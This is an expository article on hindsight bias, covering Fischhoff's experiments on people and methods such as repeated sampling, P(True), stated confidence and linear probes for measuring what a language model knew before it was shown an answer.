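# Testing whether language models can report what they knew before seeing the answer

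## Hindsight bias in people, and where a language model can hold an answer

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overstate how much one expected it. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, and the question now arises whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, show it too. Suppose a user pastes a hard chemistry question and its correct answer into a chat, then asks the model whether it would have got the question right unaided. The model replies that it would have. The reply may be accurate, but the answer already in the chat may have influenced it. Checking this requires the model's foresight estimate, which is the probability or answer it gives when nobody has shown it the solution. Its hindsight report is what it says, after seeing the answer, about what it thought or would have thought before. The methods for comparing the two come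 from experiments on people.

### The Gurkha war and the Nixon trips

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage offered reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought well and knew the mountains, and the British officers became cautious only after several defeats. One group of students read just this. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence saying how the war ended, with a different ending for each group, so that three of the four read something false. Everyone then gave a probability to each of four outcomes in the light of the passage. With 20 students to a group, the mean probabilities were:

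| Outcome | Group that read no ending | Group that read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Reading an ending made people judge it more probable, even when it was false. Fischhoff ran the same test with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. In a second sample, students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers' having learned caution late at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11.

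Fischhoff conceded that some of this rise could be justified, because someone who hears that the British won has learned something about how such wars go. In his second experiment, he therefore asked eighty other students to read the passages with their endings and answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. If they could do that, their answers should have matched those of the students who read no ending. Instead, they rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average, which is not reliably less than the earlier rise of 10.8. The result was uneven, though. The reported outcome gained in 13 of 16 comparisons, and for the British victory itself there was almost no gap (29.8% against 29.4%), which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error. In a third experiment, students who knew the ending guessed what students who did not know it had answered. Their guesses for the reported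 outcome were also too high, by 8.7 points.

Unlike these students, the people Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied in *I Knew It Would Happen* had earlier estimates of their own to remember. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students in Israel gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and six months later, the researchers asked them, without warning, to write down the same probabilities again. They asked anyone who had forgotten to give the probabilities they would have given on the eve of the trip. In a final questionnaire, the students reported which events they thought had happened.

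About three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This share was 67% when the questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. For events they believed had not happened, 57% of students mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close to an even split. Even so, outcomes were much less surprising under the remembered forecasts than under the original ones. Students believed that a tenth of the events they had originally called impossible had happened, but that hardly any of the events they remembered giving a probability under 30% had.

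### The memory design and the hypothetical design

The Nixon study uses the memory design, in which the subject gives an estimate, learns the answer, then tries to recall the estimate. Fischhoff's second Gurkha experiment uses the hypothetical design, in which the subject learns the answer first, then states what they would have said without it. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with the question of how many keys a piano has. In the memory design, a woman guesses 50, learns that there are 88, and later recalls having guessed 80. In the hypothetical design, she is told first that there are 88 and says she would have guessed 80, although people who have not seen the answer guess around 50.

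The chemistry case belongs to the hypothetical design because the model never tried the question unaided. *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976) describes the closest human match, a set of quiz experiments with paid volunteers in Oregon. Each question had two possible answers, and in the second experiment the volunteers gave the probability that a particular one was correct. Those who had not seen the solutions gave the correct answers a mean probability of .549. Those who saw each question with its solution circled, and had to respond as if they had not, gave them a mean of .645.

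The same experiment included a memory group, whose members answered the questions, spent an hour on other tasks, saw the solutions and then tried to repeat their first responses. Their figure was .605, compared with .570 for a control group that did the same without seeing any solutions, so a small part of the memory group's rise may not be due to the solutions. When asked whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese, volunteers without the solution gave the correct answer, "Chinese", a probability of 13%. The memory group remembered having given it 25%, and the hypothetical group thought they would have given it 32%.

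The hypothetical design produced the larger effect here because people in a memory experiment can often remember their original answer. In an earlier run, when volunteers were asked to recall their answers right away, they were correct more than nine times in ten, and the bias nearly vanished. This problem is worse with a language model, because its first answer normally stays in the chat, where the model can copy it.

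### What the bias consists of, and why people show it

*Hindsight Bias*, a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), divides hindsight bias into three components, though researchers had treated it as a single thing for decades. The first is distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), which researchers can measure only against a recorded earlier response. The second is seeming inevitability ("It had to happen"), a belief about the world, which researchers measure by asking people how far they agree that no other outcome was possible. The third is seeming foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), a belief about one's own ability. Some experimental evidence suggests that the three can vary independently, though Roese and Vohs call it sparse. A model's claim that it would have solved the chemistry question is about foreseeability, so it is little evidence of whether the same model would misreport an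 answer it had actually given.

The cause of the bias in people is less settled. Bernstein and colleagues sort the theories by whether they explain the bias through memory, reconstruction or motivation.

On the memory account, the correct answer interferes with the old estimate. It may overwrite the estimate or make it harder to recall. Some interference does seem to occur, since Fischhoff's memory group repeated 53% of their responses exactly, compared with 66% in the control group. Literal overwriting is harder to defend, because studies that Bernstein and colleagues review found that the bias disappears when experimenters later discredit the "correct" answer. That is easier to explain if the old estimate, or at least the knowledge behind it, has survived.

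Most researchers think the bias arises when people reconstruct an estimate they cannot retrieve. They work it out again from what they know now, which includes the answer. Someone who guessed that the Eiffel Tower was 100 metres high, and then learned that it is 324, might start from 324, adjust downwards, and stop too soon at 200. The answer may also steer the search through memory towards facts that fit it, much as the news of a British victory made the officers' caution look important. According to the abstract of *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a recent replication attempt, Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found in 2023 that the bias appeared even when people learned the values of other objects in the same domain and never saw the answer to the question itself, so the bias in that case cannot come from the answer overwriting the memory of the estimate.

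Reconstruction also explains cases where the bias is reversed. In an experiment described by Bernstein and colleagues, Yopchick and Kim told people that the less disciplined side had won a fictional battle, then asked how likely that result would seem to someone who did not know it. Their ratings were lower than those of a control group who had not been told the result. When people struggle to explain an outcome, they can come to think they would never have guessed it.

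The evidence on how motivation affects hindsight bias is mixed. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. But workers who lost their jobs found the layoffs less foreseeable than their unaffected colleagues did. Roese and Vohs suggest that control explains the difference. In their account, people who might bear some blame protect themselves by saying that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying that they did foresee it. Vanity is a poor explanation of the quiz results, however, because Fischhoff had told the hypothetical group that their responses would be used to gauge how hard the questions were.

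### Instructions and replications

Telling people to set the answer aside does very little to reduce hindsight bias. In the last of the 1976 quiz experiments, one group received a description of the bias, a worked example, and advice to think of reasons why the wrong answer might have seemed right. They claimed a prior probability of .631 for the correct answers, compared with .622 for a group given only the basic instruction. People who had not seen the answers gave .526. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff (2025) still reports no discernible effect of warnings, and says that helping people rebuild their earlier perspective might do more.

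Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case. Some of them had to write down a reason why each rival diagnosis could have been true, which reduced their hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. The 1976 instructions had recommended something similar but did not require it, which may be why they failed. Two or three alternatives seem to work best. A person who struggles to come up with a tenth may take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched.

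Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff told students to ignore the ending. They found the bias again in 890 participants, with a mean effect size of 0.60 (the groups' averages lay 0.6 standard deviations apart). They also repeated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 participants. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the effect in this second study as 0.40.

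However, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, later ran the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 Brazilians, using an analysis plan fixed in advance, and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failed replication, from 2024, but its description matches the Brazilian study so closely that the two may share data. Hundreds of papers report the bias in other settings, so a failed replication of one experiment does not put the phenomenon in doubt. It does suggest that the size of the effect in this experiment depends a good deal on who takes part or on how well the materials transfer to a new setting. There is no fixed human effect size to compare a model with, and a model that shows no bias on a few short stories may still be biased on other tasks.

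### Weights, context and activations

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and the text in its context window. The weights are numbers set by training, often many billions of them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The context window is the text the model can take in at one time, including instructions, the user's messages, any documents and whatever the model has already written.

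As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer for every token. The software stores some of these in a cache, which the model uses to draw on earlier text when it processes each new token. In the usual design, information flows only forwards, so an answer on line ten cannot change the activations already computed for lines one to nine. Literal overwriting, which was already doubtful in people, therefore has no counterpart in the cache. Reconstruction may well have one, since a report on line eleven can draw on everything above it, including the answer.

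A call is a single request to the model. It starts from the weights and the text in the request, and in the standard set-up nothing else carries over from earlier calls. A chat feels continuous because the software resends the whole conversation at each turn. The software may reuse the cache to save time, but the same text run through the same weights gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Products that advertise a memory typically save notes and insert them into later chats as text. Two calls that share no text are therefore independent.

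An answer can be in the conversation, as when a user pastes in the solution, or in the weights, because the model met it in training. An answer in the conversation is easy to remove. The experimenter deletes the solution and sends the question to a fresh copy, meaning the same model in a new conversation without the solution. Fischhoff could not do this with a student, so he had to compare people who had read the ending with different people who had not, and assume that the groups were alike. With a model, the informed and uninformed subjects share every weight, and the experimenter doesn't have to rely on an instruction to ignore the answer.

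Deleting text does not remove an answer stored in the model's weights. This doesn't matter for the chemistry question, because whatever the model learned in training is part of what it can do unaided, and the foresight estimate should include it. But it does matter for a forecasting question. If the model trained on news reports of an election result, every fresh copy has the result in its weights, and an experimenter who tells it to answer as if the election were still to come is relying on the same kind of instruction Fischhoff gave his students.

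A fresh copy shows what the model would have said. It cannot show whether a particular report drew on the model's earlier activations or came from the text alone, and for that researchers have to work on the activations directly. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off them. Write the activations at some token and layer as a vector $h$. The probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

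where $p$ is the estimated probability that the property holds, for example that the model is about to choose option A. The researcher finds the weighting $w$ and the offset $b$ from examples where the right label is known, then tests the probe on new ones. A probe that does well shows that the information is present in a form simple enough to read off. Whether the model uses that information is a separate matter, and a probe cannot settle it.

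Concept injection instead changes the activations while the model runs. To get a pattern $v$ for a concept such as "ocean", a researcher can average the activations over texts about the ocean and subtract the average over unrelated texts. During a later run, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at a chosen layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and then asks the model what it was thinking about. The word "ocean" appears nowhere in the context window, so a correct reply cannot have come from reading the text. However, the injected pattern also makes ocean-related words more likely in whatever the model writes next, so it may have produced the correct reply indirectly. A weak injection may have no visible effect, and a very strong one can turn the output into nonsense.

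## Measuring what a model knew before the answer appeared

Fischhoff's students wrote down their foresight estimates as probabilities. For a language model there are four possible records, which often give different results: its answers over many fresh calls, the probability it assigns to the tokens of an answer, the confidence it states before answering, and a linear probe on its activations just before the answer.

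Researchers use two measures to judge such records. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. A model scores well if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a random question the model gets right has higher confidence than a random one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5.

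### Repeated sampling in fresh calls

To measure what a model knew, the researcher sends it the question without the answer in many fresh calls, grades the replies, and records the share that are correct. The software usually samples at temperature 1, drawing each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which set the pattern for this work, sampled 30 answers per question and treated the share of correct ones as the ground truth for whether the model knew the answer.

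Thirty answers give a rough figure. If 20 are right, the estimate is 67%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{30}} \approx 0.09$$

so a later report of 75% on that one question would be no evidence of bias.

Lucky guesses can inflate the score. A model that picks a random number between 1 and 100 when asked for a composite number is right about three times in four. The score can also be too low if a length limit cuts off the model's answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran a small model on school mathematics problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong under the shorter limit were unfinished solutions.

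A model may also hold information that it almost never produces. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 1,000 times on each of about 1,700 factual questions. For 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in those samples.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

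A researcher can also skip the sampling and read off the probability of a given answer directly. For an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$, it is

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

With lettered options, the probability a model assigns to an answer is the probability of one letter. For open questions, it is the long-run fraction of samples at temperature 1 that would match the answer exactly. Computing this probability directly avoids sampling noise, but it divides the probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which repeated sampling with a sensible grader would count together. Long answers also score low, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one.

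Training can distort the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, while versions further trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing the raw scores behind the probabilities by 2.5 largely fixed this. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed a divisor of 4.1 for GPT-4o in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They also found that reordering the answer options changed both accuracy and confidence, so a single ordering is a poor baseline.

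To avoid the wording problem, Kadavath and colleagues used P(True), the probability a model assigns to a specific answer being correct. The researcher shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True". The method works better when the prompt includes a few worked examples, and on short-answer tasks it improves further when the model sees several of its other attempts. According to *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), later studies found that the reliability of self-assessment depends heavily on the prompt and on how the researcher extracts the number.

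P(True) needs a candidate answer in the context. If the model produced the candidate in a fresh call, no information about the official solution has leaked. If the candidate is the official solution, P(True) measures whether the model accepts an answer it is shown, which is much easier than coming up with one.

### Confidence stated before and after answering

The simplest record is to ask. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) told models not to solve a problem but to consider its difficulty and give a percentage chance of getting it right. The model then received the problem again and solved it. Finally, it gave the probability that its answer was correct. The problems came from nine datasets of factual questions, logic and mathematics. For the two commercial models the results were:

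| Model | Domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

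Stated confidence was usually more accurate after the answer, though many of the gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and Claude's confidence became worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones on logic. Five open models also usually improved, with AUROC rising by 0.02 to 0.08 in every domain. The big improvement was Claude's on mathematics, where its confidence before working through the problems did not distinguish those it would solve from those it would not.

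These models didn't see the correct answer between the two ratings, so the change came from their own work on the problem. It could easily be mistaken for hindsight bias. Comparing a model's confidence before an attempt with its later report of how confident it was after the attempt will show a gap even if the report is accurate. The baseline has to come from the same stage that the report is about.

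Stated confidence can also be almost useless for predicting whether a model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six open models how likely they were to answer each question correctly. On trivia, the AUROC of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.64.

### A linear probe on the question

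The same study tested whether the activations held more than the models stated. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran each question through the model and saved the activations at its last token, before the model had written anything. They then let the model answer and graded the result. Averaging the activations for questions it got right gives $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and averaging those it got wrong gives $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$, is a direction, and a new question with activations $h$ gets the score

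$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. The score ranks questions but is not a probability, so a researcher who wants to set it beside a stated 80% has to convert it first.

As a check, they trained another predictor on the text of the questions alone, without access to the model's activations. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, with the probe and the text predictor both trained on trivia:

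| Method | Trivia | Which country a city is in | Simple arithmetic | School mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.694 | 0.913 | 0.598 |
| Question text only | 0.759 | 0.672 | 0.449 | 0.573 |

The probe did well on factual questions but no better than chance on multi-step problems. On trivia, the text predictor beat the probe for the other five models. A probe can score well just by identifying questions that are hard for everyone. The probe usually held up better than the text predictor on new kinds of factual question, which suggests that it also detects something about the particular model. But directions trained on the smaller datasets were often unrelated, so some of them probably reflect quirks of the dataset.

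Kadavath and colleagues had faced the same problem with P(IK), the probability that "I know". This is the model's estimate, made without seeing a candidate answer, of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. They added an output to the model and trained it, along with the rest of the weights, on the results of the 30 samples. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether P(IK) tracks more than question difficulty by comparing two models, A and B, of the same size but trained on different text. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model gave higher scores to the questions that only it answered correctly, but the difference averaged only about six points, so a baseline built this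 way mostly measures how hard the question is.

### Why the record has to come before exposure

Kadavath and colleagues also put relevant material in the context. Their largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame above the question raised P(IK) to 78%. Across trivia questions, shorter articles raised P(IK) more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

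Hints for mathematics problems had a similar effect. P(IK) generally rose as the hint included more of a worked solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower values than good hints but still partly misled the model. Hints taken from a different problem lowered P(IK).

Both rodeo figures may be reasonable. P(IK) estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly given everything in its context, and with the article there it probably will. The 78% is wrong only if someone reads it as an estimate of how the model would have done without the article. A researcher who collects the "before" measure after pasting in the solution will therefore get a baseline that already reflects the solution, and may find no hindsight shift because the solution has moved both measures together.

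Instructions can contaminate a baseline too. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given level, the probabilities it assigned to the options already reflected that instruction. They had to use confidence from an earlier run without the instruction to separate the model's initial confidence from the instruction's effect.

### Predicting success while the model reasons

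For problems that need several steps, a record taken at the end of the question may simply be too early. Long reasoning also makes the signal harder to read. For one model set to reason at length, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 with a linear probe and 0.76 with a more flexible one. An alternative is to probe the first stretch of reasoning. (Whether activations reveal which answer the model will choose is a separate question from whether it will be right.)

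Kirin tried this on a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token, using logic puzzles whose answer is true, false or unknown. An earlier version of the test used everything up to the line marked as the final answer. An audit found that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe may have been detecting a stated answer instead of predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and dropped any response that had already given an answer.

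On the first set of puzzles, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. Kirin then added simple facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof, to the comparison:

| Test | Without activations | With activations | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First puzzles, token probabilities only | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
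| 1,164 new puzzles, with question facts | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| 2,000 school mathematics problems, with question facts | 0.620 | 0.678 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |
| The new puzzles on a related model, with question facts | 0.689 | 0.709 | 0.021 (−0.034 to 0.076) |

None of the last three gains is clearly above zero. Pairs of right and wrong answers to the same puzzle give better evidence, because the probe can't tell them apart by judging how hard the puzzle is. On the new puzzles, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, but a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question and those first 48 tokens did so in 75%. The probe managed 53% on the mathematics problems and 57% on the related model, neither clearly better than chance. So there is some early sign of how the reasoning will end, at least on one task, but much of it can be found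 in the text without the activations.

### Whether the model acts on its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models act on their confidence, which a probe alone cannot show. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and used the probability it gave its chosen option as its confidence. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones much better than question difficulty did. When that confidence was 77%, it was about as likely to abstain as to answer. Still, confidence accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in whether it abstained, on the measure they used.

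They also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its certainty. In all four models tested, this stated confidence correlated only weakly with the token probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4). It was worse than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict when a model would abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, probes on the activations just before the answer could partly recover both measures, and each contained information that the other lacked.

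A causal test used concept injection on Gemma. The injected pattern was the difference between the model's average activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. This pattern, or its opposite, was injected while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained 28.2% of the time. It abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

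This is good evidence that something in the activations before the answer controls whether the model answers, but it is less clear that it is confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the activation pattern may partly encode a readiness to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is almost the same as the outcome they are explaining, whether the model abstains.

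### One question on which the records disagree

Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Here is how three measures scored the candidate answers:

| Candidate | Correct? | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
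| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method, as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. Of the eight pairs in this example, token probability ranks three correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. In 1,000 samples, the model sometimes produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

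Gemma was not asked for its confidence before it answered. Suppose it had said 75%, which is plausible given how strongly it favoured BMW. Its stated confidence would then indicate that it probably knew the answer, the samples and token probabilities would indicate that it almost certainly did not, and the probe would indicate that it did.

Suppose a user shows Gemma the answer "Volvo Buses" and asks whether it knew that. The reply "I would have said so" would be false, as the 1,000 samples show. "I would have recognised it" would be half true, because P(True) is high for "Volvo Buses" but just as high for "BMW Group". The probe supports a third reply, "The information was in there somewhere". But this probe, unlike the one trained on questions alone, scores a question together with a candidate answer, so someone had to supply the words "Volvo Buses" first. A foresight estimate must be made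 without seeing the answer, so repeated sampling is the best of the four records for it.

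## Scoring a report made after the answer, and when a shift is an error

Once a researcher has a foresight estimate and a hindsight report for the same question, the gap between them can be turned into a score. Let $f$ be the foresight estimate, $y$ the hindsight report and $a$ the disclosed answer. The hindsight shift is

$$s = y - f$$

with the sign reversed when $a$ is below $f$, so that a positive shift always means movement towards the disclosed answer. The per-item error is the size of the gap whichever way it points, $|y - f|$.

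A shift of 15 points is modest if the first estimate was 60 points off and large if it was 20 points off. To allow for this, Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011), in *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age*, use an index that they credit to Hell and colleagues:

$$I = \frac{f - y}{f - a}$$

Suppose the first estimate was 40, the answer is 100 and the person recalls having said 55. The index is 15/60 = 0.25, because the recalled estimate is a quarter of the way from the first estimate to the answer. (Psychologists usually multiply by 100 and report 25.) Exact recall gives 0, repeating the answer gives 1, and moving away from the answer gives a negative number. Because the index is a ratio, researchers can average it across questions with different scales, such as the number of keys on a piano and the length of the Nile.

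| First estimate | Answer | Report | Shift | Per-item error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 55 | +15 | 15 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 100 | 60 | +20 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | −20 | 20 | −0.50 |
| 98 | 100 | 94 | −4 | 4 | −2.00 |

The last row shows a weakness of the index. When the first estimate was nearly right, a small slip produces a very large score, and when it was exactly right, the index is undefined. This will come up often because language models answer many factual questions correctly. Dropping those questions solves the arithmetic problem but leaves only questions the model got wrong, so it is safer to report the raw shift as well.

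The 2011 study also subtracts the index for control questions, whose answers the participants never saw. People who have forgotten their first answer seldom give the same one again, and someone whose first guess was far off will probably guess closer to the truth the second time. The subtraction removes this shift, which isn't caused by learning the answer.

### Why the average shift can mislead

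The middle two rows of the table describe a model that gave two events probabilities of 40% and 60%, learned that both had happened, and then reported its earlier estimates as 60% and 40%. Its mean shift is 0 and its mean per-item error is 20. A researcher who looked only at the mean shift would conclude that the model reports its earlier estimates accurately, although it misreported both.

Squaring the shifts separates the two problems. For $n$ questions with mean shift $\bar{s}$,

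$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2 = \bar{s}^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

The first term on the right is the consistent bias, and the second is the scatter around it. In the example, all 400 squared points are scatter. Fischhoff compared students who had read an ending with students who had not. Because no student gave both numbers, the comparison could measure only the consistent bias.

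Scatter can come from real misreporting in opposite directions, but it can also be sampling noise. Suppose the estimate and the report each have a standard error $\sigma$ of 9 points, which is about what 30 samples give. If the noise follows a normal curve, the expected gap between them is

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma \approx 10 \text{ points}$$

even for a model with no bias at all. The same noise does little harm to the mean shift, which over 100 questions would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The mean shift is therefore the better measure of whether answers pull reports towards them. The per-item error matters more to a user who has a single report and wants to know how far to trust it, but it means little until the researcher has measured how large it is without any answer.

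A mean shift of 5 points could come from a small movement on every question or a large one on a few. In their 2016 chapter, Bernstein and colleagues distinguish the occurrence of hindsight bias (how often reports move towards the answer) from its magnitude (how far the incorrectly recalled reports move).

### Failed recollection and biased reconstruction

None of these scores shows how a wrong report came about. Erdfelder and Buchner (1998) addressed this in *Decomposing the hindsight bias* with a multinomial processing tree, a branching diagram of the steps that could lead to each kind of response. The researcher estimates the probability of each branch from how often each kind of response occurs.

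Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias*, describe the procedure. It is a memory design with numerical questions, in which people learn the correct answers to only half. For each question, the researcher notes only the order of three numbers: the first answer, the correct answer and the recalled answer. If the first answer was too low, the recalled one can be lower still, equal to it, between it and the correct answer, equal to the correct answer, or higher than both. Five matching orders cover first answers that were too high. Counting all ten separately for questions with and without the answer gives 20 frequencies, which the researcher uses to estimate 13 parameters. Four of these matter most:

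| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $r_C$ | Chance of recalling the first answer without having seen the correct one |
| $r_E$ | Chance of recalling the first answer after seeing the correct one |
| $b$ | Chance that the correct answer biases the reconstruction, once recall has failed |
| $c$ | Chance that a biased reconstruction simply repeats the correct answer |

Someone who has seen the correct answer recalls their first answer with probability $r_E$. Otherwise they reconstruct it, and the reconstruction is biased with probability $b$. An unbiased reconstruction can still land on the first answer by luck, with a small probability $u$, or on the correct answer with the same probability. Multiplying along the branches gives

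$$P(y = f) = r_E + (1 - r_E)(1 - b)\,u$$

$$P(y = a) = (1 - r_E)\,[\,b\,c + (1 - b)\,u\,]$$

With $r_E = 0.6$, $b = 0.5$, $c = 0.2$ and $u = 0.02$, a person would repeat their first answer on 604 questions out of 1,000 and give the correct answer as their own on 44, 40 times by adopting it and four times by luck. Fitting the model means working backwards from observed counts to these parameters. The control questions show how reconstructions are distributed when the person hasn't seen the correct answer. If reconstructions on the other questions fall on the correct answer's side more often than that, the excess is evidence of bias.

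The difference $r_C - r_E$ is the recollection bias, the extent to which seeing the answer makes the first estimate harder to recall. Coolin and colleagues cite a review of 34 experimental conditions in which it averaged 0.03 and ranged from −0.05 to 0.22. So most of the hindsight bias in these experiments arises when people reconstruct an estimate they cannot recall.

The same overall bias can have different causes. The 2011 study tested 194 people aged 3 to 95 and found more bias in preschoolers and older adults than in people of the ages between. The preschoolers tended to substitute the correct answer for their own. The older adults forgot their first answers and gave numbers that were closer to the correct answers but did not match them.

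The tree would suit a long conversation in which a language model gives hundreds of numerical estimates, sees half the answers, and must then report its original estimates. The difference $r_C - r_E$ would show whether seeing the answers makes the model worse at finding those estimates. The parameter $b$ would measure how often its reports are biased when it fails to find them, and $c$ how often those biased reports repeat the answer.

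However, an exact match would not prove that the model had retrieved its earlier estimate. A model that answers 50 on most fresh calls can answer 50 again without using the earlier text. The researcher can measure how often this happens with fresh copies, and would have to use that rate in place of the small allowance for luck. If the first estimate is no longer in the context window, the model has nothing to recall, and $r_C$ and $r_E$ mostly measure its consistency. The tree also requires numerical questions, because the reported probability of something that happened cannot exceed 100%. Coolin and colleagues warn that pooling people with different abilities can distort the estimates, so a researcher should fit the tree to each language model separately.

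### Why some hindsight shift may be rational

So far, every gap between report and estimate has counted as an error. In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that a rational person should show some of this gap. His argument concerns credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. People who put the chance of something at 75% would rarely bet much against their real credence being 72% or 78%.

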